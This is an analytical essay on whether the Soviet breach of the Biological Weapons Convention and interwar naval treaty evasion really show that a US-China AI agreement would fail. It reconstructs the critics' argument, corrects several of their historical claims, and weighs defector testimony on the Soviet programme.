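# Soviet Biological Weapons and Interwar Naval Cheating as Precedents Against AI Restraint

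## The treaties, the violations and the argument drawn from them

Opponents of an international agreement on artificial intelligence often cite the Soviet biological weapons programme and the evasion of naval limits by Japan and Germany between the world wars. The Soviet Union ran its programme in secret, in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans such weapons. Between 1919 and 1936, the major powers signed a series of agreements capping warships and fleets. Japan and Germany built some ships heavier than those agreements allowed, and both later left the agreements. Critics of AI restraint conclude that a rival will sign, then cheat or withdraw, leaving the honest party at a disadvantage.

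The proposed agreement would be between the United States and China, and none exists so far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May 2026 and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. So the two governments are talking, and the dispute is over binding limits. It does not follow party lines. Semafor quoted James Lankford, a Republican senator, in favour of talks that lead to "some kind of international agreement". It also quoted Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property.

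### The argument as its users make it

The clearest short statement of the argument is *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that the R Street Institute, a free-market Washington think tank, published the week before the Beijing summit. It describes two ways an agreement can fail. A party can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners stay constrained, as Japan did when it renounced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 in 1934. Or a party can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention while it built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. R Street attributes both failures to the same causes: verification (the measures by which parties check on each other, such as inspections and declarations) was difficult, and parties lost little by defecting. It argues that AI is worse on both counts. The number of parameters in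 a model, the values that training adjusts, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a lawful research programme looks just like an unlawful one. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," R Street writes. It accepts hotlines and voluntary norms but objects to anything enforceable.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues more bluntly that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American law would force American firms to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They see the same pattern in Germany under the Treaty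 of Versailles and in Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. They add that China would have a motive to seek a treaty even without cheating, because it lags in models and chips and so gains from anything that slows the leader.

Dodge and Hochberg's history of Versailles differs somewhat from the usual story. They say that the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to punish them, a problem that better inspections would not have solved.

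Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, writes in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that American officials who had championed agreements with Moscow became invested in the process and were reluctant to reveal its failures. Durns also doubts that US intelligence would catch Chinese cheating on AI, because Beijing broke up much of the American spy network in China about fifteen years ago.

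James Lewis's argument differs somewhat from the others discussed here. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Lewis called AI agreements premature, arguing that successful arms control needs a shared scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis and that neither Beijing nor Moscow seems willing to discuss AI risk seriously. In Lewis's view, it also needs lasting thresholds, like those for payload and range in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states. Nobody yet understands AI well enough to write the equivalent. Lewis does worry about bad faith, but in setting a treaty's terms rather than in breaking them. In conventional arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Lewis would supplement existing treaties, including the BWC, before writing a new one.

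None of these four pieces sets out its reasoning as formal premises, but the common argument can bear the following reconstruction:

1. A rival state will cheat on a limit, or leave it, once doing so pays.
2. When it cheats, the other parties will not find out in time to respond.
3. The party that keeps the agreement loses ground that it cannot easily win back.
4. AI work is at least as easy to hide as germ weapons or oversized warships were.

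Conclusion: the United States should not accept binding limits on AI.

R Street relies on all four premises, but its naval example can support only the first and third, since Japan announced its departure and there was nothing to detect. Dodge and Hochberg in effect replace premise 2 with the claim that the other parties will find out and do nothing, and Durns partly holds both claims. Premise 4 is a technical claim about computers and laboratories, which history cannot establish. But if AI work turns out to be hard to hide, the first three premises show mainly that a treaty without checks is dangerous, which hardly anyone disputes.

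### The naval limits and whom they bound

Short accounts of interwar naval cheating tend to conflate five agreements that had different parties. Germany, for example, never joined the Washington Treaty, and Japan was not a party to the 1935 limits on Germany.

| Agreement | States under the limits | Main limits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, naval clauses (1919) | Germany | No ship above 10,000 tons, no submarines | Until Hitler's open break in 1935 |
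| Washington (1922) | US, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and carriers; size and guns of individual ships | August 1923 to 31 December 1936 |
| London (1930) | US, Britain and Japan for fleet totals; France and Italy signed the rest | No new battleships, with exceptions for France and Italy; totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines | To 31 December 1936 |
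| Anglo-German (1935) | Germany, towards Britain | German fleet at 35% of the British, submarines at 45% | June 1935 until Germany denounced it in 1939 |
| London (1936) | US, France, British Empire | Size and guns of individual ships, no fleet totals; advance notice of building | From 1937 |

The Washington treaty, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Other warships, except carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or, if new, carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build. Tonnage was measured as standard displacement, the weight of the ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition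 and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water. A government replacing a battleship or carrier had to tell the others its dimensions, its displacement, and the dates of its keel-laying and completion. The treaty provided for no inspections, so governments relied on the declared figures and on what their attachés could see from shore.

The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended tonnage limits to smaller ships, but only for the three largest navies. Japan got 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers against 180,000 for the United States, and parity in submarines at 52,700 tons. If shipbuilding by a power outside the three threatened one of them, that state could announce an increase in its own tonnage and go ahead, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion.

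Japan had left the treaty system by 1936, and NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists only the United States, France and the British Empire as parties to the second London treaty. They dropped the limits on fleet totals, kept the 35,000-ton ceiling, and promised to give each other the particulars of every major ship at least four months before laying its keel. This treaty also had an escape clause, under which the new 14-inch limit on guns would revert to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937.

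The victors imposed Germany's naval limits at Versailles in 1919. According to RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015), the treaty banned Germany from having submarines or any ship bigger than a 10,000-ton cruiser. By 1935 Hitler had broken openly with the treaty's military terms, and Britain then negotiated a more generous deal with Germany in about two weeks. The percentages in the table come from German History in Documents and Images, which gives the British motive as preventing another arms race while preserving naval supremacy. RGS History calls the result a limitation of expansion, which seems right, since the deal permitted the submarines that Versailles had banned. The episode is probably the best naval evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's point about political will, and it involved no secrecy.

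R Street's commentary incorrectly describes Japan as withdrawing in 1934 and beginning unrestricted construction while the other powers were still living with limits that Japan no longer recognised. Under Article XXIII, the Washington Treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, on two years' notice, and would then "terminate as regards all the Contracting Powers". Japan's notice therefore released the Americans and the British on the same day as the Japanese. Any limits they accepted after that came under a new treaty, which they chose to sign knowing that Japan was outside it.

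Part of R Street's point still holds. Navies take years to rebuild, and together the two treaties had stopped most battleship construction from late 1921 to the end of 1936. A power that planned for the expiry date could have its designs and yards ready. But the pause had also held back Japan's battleships, and Japan's intentions were no surprise. Tokyo had been signalling for months that it would no longer accept the old limits, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and American and British leaders, who were sure they would win a race, raised no alarm. The *Los Angeles Times* greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!" But the Naval Institute article also cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the collapse of those talks as the start of a race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

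### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of germ weapons, while the BWC bans having them. Under Article I, in the copy posted by Kenya's interior ministry (2024), each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or the means of delivering them as weapons. Article II gave each party nine months from entry into force to destroy any it held or divert them to peaceful use.

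Under that wording, whether the work is legal depends on its purpose. A culture of anthrax may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant, even if both grew it in the same model of fermenter. This is dual use, meaning that the same equipment can serve civilian and military ends. The naval treaties had no close equivalent, because a 40,000-ton battleship was illegal under them whatever its owner intended to do with it.

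The treaty also has no inspection system because of how it was drafted. Britain submitted a draft in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed a separate germ weapons treaty until 1971, when it changed its position, and the two superpowers then negotiated the final text between them. They deleted the British draft's ban on research and its verification provisions, according to lecture slides on the Soviet programme from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. It is unclear how much the deletion weakened the treaty. The British had said that verifying such a treaty was not technically possible at the time, so their provisions presumably fell well short of giving inspectors free access to laboratories.

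That left a complaints procedure. According to the UN leaflet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations and can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union could block an investigation with its veto on the Council.

The United States had little reason to press for more. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the country had finished destroying its stocks by the middle of 1971, most of a year before any state signed the treaty. Officials thought the weapons had little military value. This bears directly on premise 3. R Street is right that the parties that kept the BWC constrained their programmes while the Soviets built theirs, but the United States had already given up its programme before the treaty. The treaty removed only the option of restarting it, and perhaps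 reduced American vigilance. Costlow, writing for the same institute as Dodge, draws a general lesson from the Washington naval conference, that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made. If so, the honest party often gives up less than the argument assumes, and the treaty also achieves less.

R Street says the Soviet Union started its secret work "immediately after signing". The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in February 1975, declaring that it possessed no biological weapons, and the prohibitions took effect the following month. Whatever Soviet laboratories did between signing in April 1972 and March 1975 showed bad faith on a large scale, but only their weapons work after that breached an agreement in force.

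### Breach, withdrawal and stretching

A state breaches an agreement when it does something the agreement forbids while still bound by it. The Soviet programme after March 1975 is the clearest case, and Japanese and German ships that exceeded their permitted weight while the limits still applied are others. A state withdraws when it leaves openly, by giving the notice the agreement requires, and then builds without limits. Japan gave such notice in 1934. Critics often call both "defection", but a government prepared for one is not necessarily prepared for the other. Inspectors might catch a breach, but they can do very little about a withdrawal, which the departing state has already announced. A long notice period helps in that case, as does the ability to build quickly once it ends. R Street's claim that the BWC failed "for the same reason" as the Washington Treaty therefore looks mistaken,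 because Japan announced its departure and better verification was not needed to detect it.

The BWC allows a state to withdraw if it gives three months' notice and a statement of reasons. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn at any time but chose to stay in and cheat, presumably because it valued secrecy more than legality and because giving notice might have led its rivals to rearm.

Germany's exit in 1939 does not fit neatly as either a withdrawal or a breach. Germany publicly denounced the 1935 agreement, arguing that Britain's policy of "encirclement" had removed its basis (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that the agreement was expressly permanent and that the exchange of notes set out how the parties could modify it (WW2DB, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). The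 exit was public, as a withdrawal would be, but at least on the British reading it was also illegal and so resembled a breach.

Other behaviour stayed within the letter of the rules. The Washington Treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons, so a navy could legally build smaller ones without using up its carrier allowance. The 1930 treaty closed this gap by redefining carriers to include vessels of any displacement, but it opened another by exempting most surface warships of 600 tons or less. Exploiting such gaps is evidence that designers read treaties carefully, not that a state will cheat. Anyone who drafts a numerical limit should expect many designs to fall just below it.

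### The opposite lesson

People who want limits on AI also cite the BWC, and they mostly accept the facts that R Street relies on, but they blame the cheating on the lack of inspectors. The first lesson at the end of the CISSM slides is that without verification a state was able to cheat for eighteen years on a treaty covering strategic weapons. The slides then criticize the United States for blocking an attempt to fix this. Negotiators had worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added verification measures to the BWC, and Washington rejected the draft. In September 2025 Trump revived the idea, telling the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treats the pledge as a rare political opening.

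The most ambitious AI proposal rests on the same thinking. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current applications available. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. They make verification central because the parties would not trust each other. They therefore grant premise 1, or something close to it, and try to defeat premise 2.

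A different reply is to dispute premise 1 itself. A commentator in Townhall (2026) conceded that Chinese companies cheat, steal AI chips and distil American models (train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones). The writer still favoured coordination on a narrow set of dangers, arguing that a threat from a Chinese company's AI endangers Beijing too. If breaking a limit mainly hurts the state that breaks it, cheating is not in that state's interest and the precedents are much weaker evidence against restraint. This argument can only work for some limits, since the Soviet leadership evidently did not see its own germ weapons as enough of a danger to itself to stop.

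Even with inspections, the Soviet programme might have gone undetected. Lewis notes that equipment for brewing beer can also make biological weapons, and that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work there. (Lewis refers to germ weapons, while the American allegation concerned nerve gas, but the difficulty is similar.) Supporters of an AI agreement therefore need to show that AI is easier to check than biology, not just that the BWC had no verification.

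How plausible that is depends on what the agreement would limit. Scher and colleagues propose restricting both the scale of AI training and certain kinds of dangerous research. Training requires computing power (compute), which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, so a limit on training would probably require the parties to declare and count chips. Chips are physical objects, which gives the comparison with warships some merit, though whether compute can serve as the measure for limits, as tonnage did, is a technical question. 19FortyFive attributes part of the Washington Treaty's success to battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". R Street's complaint about parameters does not apply to a limit based on chips, which can be counted without counting parameters.

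Dodge and Hochberg's position on chips is a little awkward. They say that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They also say that the United States and its allies control the chokepoints for advanced chips and should use them to deny China the technology, with controls that reach hardware already sold. Enforcing this would require knowing roughly where the chips are. They answer that current enforcement leaks badly, and cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. That is a fair point against a chip treaty, but it also counts against their own policy.

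Prohibited research would be hard to detect. An experiment that makes training more efficient may need only a few people and a modest number of chips, and from outside it would look like ordinary work. A rule against it would have to be based on the content and purpose of the work, as Article I of the BWC is. Scher and colleagues' proposal would include a research ban, a kind of provision that the superpowers removed from the British draft of the BWC in 1971.

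## Insider testimony on the Soviet programme

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from scientists and managers of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that housed much of it. The officers who ran the military side have either said nothing or denied that the work was offensive. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions. Their testimony therefore gives much detail about laboratories and cover stories but little about war plans or why the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted the weapons at all.

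Vladimir Pasechnik, the first important defector, directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, in Leningrad, and fled to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March 1989, which appears to be a mistake.) Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was a military doctor who ran one of the largest production plants, then became Biopreparat's first deputy chief, and left for the United States in 1992. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, later published a memoir.

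The best documents come from Vitalii Kataev, a defence official on the staff of the Party's Central Committee. His papers on Soviet weapons and arms talks fill twenty boxes, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of several that deal with biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas combined the documents and testimony in a 900-page history in 2012. They interviewed dozens of other people and about a dozen of the programme's former scientists, who are a small sample of a very large organisation.

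### Size and organisation

Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, reports that the programme had about 65,000 staff at 40 to 50 sites. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, also reports 40 to 50 sites and divides them among four branches. The staff figures in the table are Smithson's.

| Branch | Part in the programme | Staff |
|---|---|---|
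| Ministry of Defence | Military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea | about 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Research institutes, production plants and reserve plants under civilian cover | about 30,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | Around a dozen research and anti-plague institutes that looked for useful germs | no separate figure |

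The three staff figures add up to 55,000, so the health institutes, the Academy of Sciences and smaller contributors would have to supply the rest of the 65,000. Smithson has visited sixteen of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, but takes these numbers largely from Alibek, so the 65,000 figure comes mostly from one defector. The site counts are also somewhat imprecise, though nobody who has studied the programme disputes that it was enormous. Leitenberg's lecture slides for CISSM list five main Biopreparat facilities and forty additional ones, which is nearly the total given for all four branches. Perhaps the lists differ in whether they count reserve plants.

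Biopreparat was civilian in little more than name. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the military's own germ weapons work, also funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its personnel. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) stood above both and oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons.

Much of the programme was production capacity rather than weapons. According to Leitenberg, it had at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. This is a severe form of the dual-use problem, because an inspector arriving before the order might find only a factory with more equipment than its products seemed to need.

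### Keeping the secret

To conceal the programme, Soviet officials called germ weapons "special problems" in party documents and gave institutes post office box numbers instead of street addresses. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that were left off Soviet maps. Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters occupied the former mansion of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnov, behind a concrete wall on a side street.

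The next layer of cover was real civilian work. About 15% of a Biopreparat institute's work was civilian, according to the CISSM slides, and managers could describe that part to local people. Some facilities made and even exported veterinary products and medicines. The Soviet Union also had a large microbiological industry, so another institute full of fermenters did not look strange.

Institute staff heard different stories depending on their rank. The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian research. People with more access heard a "closed legend", that the work was military but purely defensive. Only those with what the Soviets called F clearance officially learned that it was offensive. One scientist threw up within minutes of learning what the research was for. Smithson describes a further level for people briefed on particular weapons, and says that staff signed a secrecy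 agreement at every step.

At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of 4,200 staff had F clearance, the top level. If the same ratio held across all 65,000 employees, which nobody has shown, fewer than 500 people would have had official knowledge that the programme was offensive. The number of employees is therefore a poor guide to the number of potential witnesses. Most employees could have told a foreign government only that security was tight and that they were not allowed to discuss their work with the laboratory next door.

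The rest did not necessarily believe the cover stories. Domaradskij remarked that only someone with milk still wet on the lips could fail to understand what the work was for. The clearances probably did more to keep staff from getting proof than to keep them from suspecting. A junior researcher might guess correctly and still have no document, no view of the whole programme and nobody safe to tell.

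The KGB, the security service, kept two departments in every institute, which controlled the documents and all communications. It let only a handful of trusted scientists travel abroad. Military officers at Biopreparat lived under civilian identities. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes Alibek carrying two internal passports, one for a civilian employee and one showing a military rank. Scientists who objected to the work had no free press or independent court to turn to, and most felt they could not resign.

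The authorities also gave the staff a justification. Military scientists knew about the BWC, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it and that their job was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported its entry into force but did not print Article I or II, so readers would not have learned exactly what the treaty banned. The KGB told staff at briefings that the United States had its own programme, but never offered any evidence. Some scientists found these briefings crude.

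The programme's managers also kept information from other parts of the government. Pasechnik's defection made this harder because the Foreign Ministry now had to prepare for questions. On 5 January 1990 the ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution, proposing to tell the West that Moscow was investigating the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk and to exchange some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January that the exchange would contradict every previous Soviet statement. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee officials, one of them Kataev, complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons, even to the few people who received the draft. Hoffman published the memoranda.

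In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest, and the VPK and Biopreparat wrote the reply. Alibek took the reply to Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat. The CISSM slides quote Karpov's response as "I know that none of what is written here is true," while Alibek's own book gives it as "A lie from beginning to end." In both versions, Karpov recognised that his own side had given him a false statement, but he had no power to change it.

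So the claim that the programme deceived Soviet diplomats is only partly right. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, struggled to get fuller information, but Hoffman counts him among the officials who knew of the concealment. In July 1990 a group met twice in the office of Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, to draft what Shevardnadze would tell the US secretary of state. The Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons* is a translation of the resulting text, which includes the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later mentioned the episode in a memoir without giving details, and added that lying is always unproductive.

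### Why Moscow did it

Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion of the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC, while Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either dating, Moscow signed a ban it had already decided to break. R Street's account, in which the secret work began after signature, is if anything too generous to Moscow. But the timing also makes the case an awkward fit for premise 1, that a rival will cheat once cheating is to its advantage. There was no initial period of compliance, and it is hard to think of anything in how the treaty later operated that would have changed Moscow's mind.

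One explanation for the Soviet effort to apply the new biology to weapons is that it was a way to get research money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist rising fast in the Party, was a scientific adviser to the Politburo. Soviet genetics was badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the accepted science of inheritance. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new biology for weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov supposedly also said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal.

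The story is, however, consistent with the leadership's decision to follow its secret military decree with another in 1974 that promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons and saw them as a route to political power and to funds for favoured colleagues.

Ovchinnikov's proposal also needed a supporter in the army, and Zilinskas points to Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the army's germ weapons work since the 1950s and whom Domaradskij called its leading ideologue. According to Domaradskij, that work was producing so little by the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Many officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to continue and expand the programme. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader,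 disliked military questions and generally left them to the defence ministry, so Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff in effect made the decision.

Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who co-wrote the 2012 history, seem to differ here. Zilinskas thinks there was probably no opposition within the General Staff to acquiring the new weapons. Leitenberg's CISSM slides describe the ministry as unenthusiastic about the decision and say that it partly carried on with its older methods. Neither has much direct evidence. Zilinskas relies on two volumes of interviews with former planners for how Soviet commanders chose weapons, neither of which contains the word "biological".

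The explanation for the Soviet programme that best suits critics of AI agreements is that it promised a one-sided advantage. The United States had just given up its biological weapons, so a secret Soviet arsenal would have no counterpart and its victims would have no defences ready. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, described the attitude of the foreign minister and the military as cynical deception. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, reportedly thought germ weapons cost pennies on the dollar compared with other arms. But Zilinskas notes that a secret weapon cannot deter anybody. Its main use would have been surprise in war, and we would expect to find careful plans for that, but none have come to light.

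The remaining possibility is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. Some evidence suggests that they distrusted Nixon's renunciation. The Soviet health minister toured the former American germ warfare laboratories in August 1972, while they were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officers may also have assumed that an American military journal's article on weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups reflected official policy, as it would have in Moscow. But the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to raw reports, and Zilinskas thinks they must have known that the American programme was over. Leitenberg adds that their agencies never found an active American programme between 1971 and 1992.

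These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories, Smirnov wanted to save a struggling programme, and both needed an American threat or an American weakness to show the leadership. The 1971 papers that would show what the leaders themselves believed remain closed. The two men's motives matter for the argument about AI because premise 1 treats the rival as a single calculating actor. If the Soviet breach began partly as a bid for funding, penalties aimed at the state might have meant little to the people pressing for it.

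### The American disinformation effort

American agencies gave Moscow false grounds for suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army passed misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence, partly through double agents. After Nixon's renunciation, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until 1971. The operation, which Leitenberg calls "incomprehensibly foolish", stopped in mid-1971, before the BWC opened for signature. It is unclear whether anybody sent a correction.

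Leitenberg concluded that the false messages did not influence the Soviet choice, although they stopped only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion. The messages do not appear in the available Central Committee documents or in the second-hand accounts of Ovchinnikov's memorandum and the 1971 decision. None of the informants had heard of them. Leitenberg reached his conclusion after further interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists.

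This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, so it is not very surprising that they don't mention an intelligence report from 1970. Most of the scientists would have lacked the clearance to see one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas had been more cautious in the 2012 book, writing that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. It seems safest to say that nobody has shown the operation had any effect, and that the programme had enough other sponsors to explain it without one.

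If fear of American cheating had driven the Soviet programme, inspections of American sites might have removed the motive. But the Soviet reaction to the 1972 tour suggests that such inspections would have done little to reassure the Soviets.

### How far to trust Alibek

In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that a general summoned him to army headquarters in the winter of 1988 and told him the leadership had decided to arm SS-18 missiles with germs. The SS-18 was a giant intercontinental missile with multiple warheads that could reach any city in the United States. According to Alibek, three colonels then asked how quickly Biopreparat could supply the agents. He also writes that the Soviet Union had already adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles to carry germs in the 1970s.

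Leitenberg rejects Alibek's claim and says no evidence of any biological warhead for an intercontinental missile has turned up. According to the CISSM slides, the claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings, and the American intelligence community does not believe the weapon existed. Work on an SS-18 version had begun in the 1970s and stalled, which contradicts Alibek's statement that nobody had considered the missile for this role before 1988. The 2012 book states that the Soviets never completed or tested such a system.

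Smithson cites that book, published thirteen years earlier, but still repeats the SS-18 claim as fact, along with an estimate of how many people one missile could kill, and does not mention the objections. Smithson also writes that an institute at Obolensk contains fermenters 42 storeys tall, which cannot be right. Smithson has valuable first-hand knowledge of the sites but relies heavily on Alibek for claims about weapons, so the article is not independent confirmation of those claims.

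Perhaps the meeting took place roughly as Alibek describes. Even so, a decision to arm missiles does not show that a working warhead existed, and Soviet ministries announced many plans they never carried out. *Biohazard* also gives reason for caution, because Alibek says that Biopreparat paid little attention to deployment and that this was his first encounter with anyone from the unit responsible for arming missiles. It is harder to explain why he left the matter out of his debriefings.

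The production figures raise a similar problem. Alibek and Handelman write that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviets made or could make. Still, the capacity of the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, astonished Western visitors. The plant's size confirms that the Soviet Union could have produced large amounts after mobilising, but does little to establish how much it had stockpiled.

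None of this discredits Alibek's central account. Pasechnik had described the organisation three years earlier, the Kataev papers confirm that the leadership knew about it, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Alibek is probably reliable about Biopreparat's structure, secrecy and personalities, which he experienced daily, and much less so about missiles and stockpiles, where other evidence suggests otherwise. He also wrote the book to persuade Western readers that their defences were dangerously weak. That is no reason to disbelieve it, but it gave him an incentive to choose the larger number wherever he had a choice.

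### What the programme gained

By 1990, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents with delivery systems, but its stockpile held only older agents developed without genetic engineering. The new research, which was the whole point of the 1971 decision, succeeded only between about 1984 and 1990. By then Pasechnik had defected and Western governments were pressing Moscow to stop. Leitenberg told the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014) that the Soviets never produced and stockpiled the newer agents. Smithson disagrees and reports yearly production of an antibiotic-resistant plague agent.

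The means of delivery were even weaker. The military had spray tanks and cluster bombs for medium-range bombers, with about twenty aircraft assigned to the spray tanks, according to the CISSM slides. These bombers could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets must have been NATO forces in Europe, or China. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed thought the target was China, but they were guessing or repeating what military colleagues had told them.

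Zilinskas considers other uses, including spreading disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. That might have appealed to a general in 1971, when Soviet planners thought such a war would leave them worse off than the Americans, but it would have required a way to get the germs across an ocean. A former Biopreparat institute director told The Spectator (1993) that the organisation's council had also discussed releases by special forces or terrorists, which a government could deny. Such sabotage would not have needed bombers, but it would not have needed thousands of tons of agent either, so it can hardly explain the reserve plants.

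Leitenberg suggests in his slides that if the delivery plans were as weak as they look, the programme had "run amok". A few officials in the 15th Directorate, the VPK and the Central Committee staff set policy, with no legislature or independent body to ask what the weapons were for. On this view, secrecy protected the programme from Soviet critics as well as foreign ones.

This is rather poor evidence for premise 3, that the honest party loses ground it cannot easily win back. After about eighteen years of successful cheating, the Soviet Union had an arsenal of old agents, an impressive body of research and no obvious way to turn either into an advantage over the United States. But the newer agents were close to production when political changes interrupted the work, and a few more years might have changed the balance. Western governments also knew little about the weakness of Soviet delivery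 while it mattered, so they could not have relied on it. Still, the case suggests that a secret lead in research may be worth much less than it appears if the cheating state cannot build, test and rehearse using what it has invented without being detected.

### Gorbachev's failure to stop it

Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap thousands of nuclear missiles and 40,000 tanks, but the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons. Kataev's papers show that the Politburo was already discussing them in November 1986. It did so because a chemical weapons ban then under negotiation would include visits to suspect sites, and Soviet officials expected that inspectors might also find the biological stockpile.

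In response, the Politburo decided to destroy the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons within about eighteen months, while keeping the rest of the programme. The defence ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Advanced research continued throughout. This history is useful for designing AI agreements because the prospect of inspectors, under a treaty not yet signed, influenced the leadership more than the BWC had in over a decade. However, the leadership chose to destroy only what inspectors could find.

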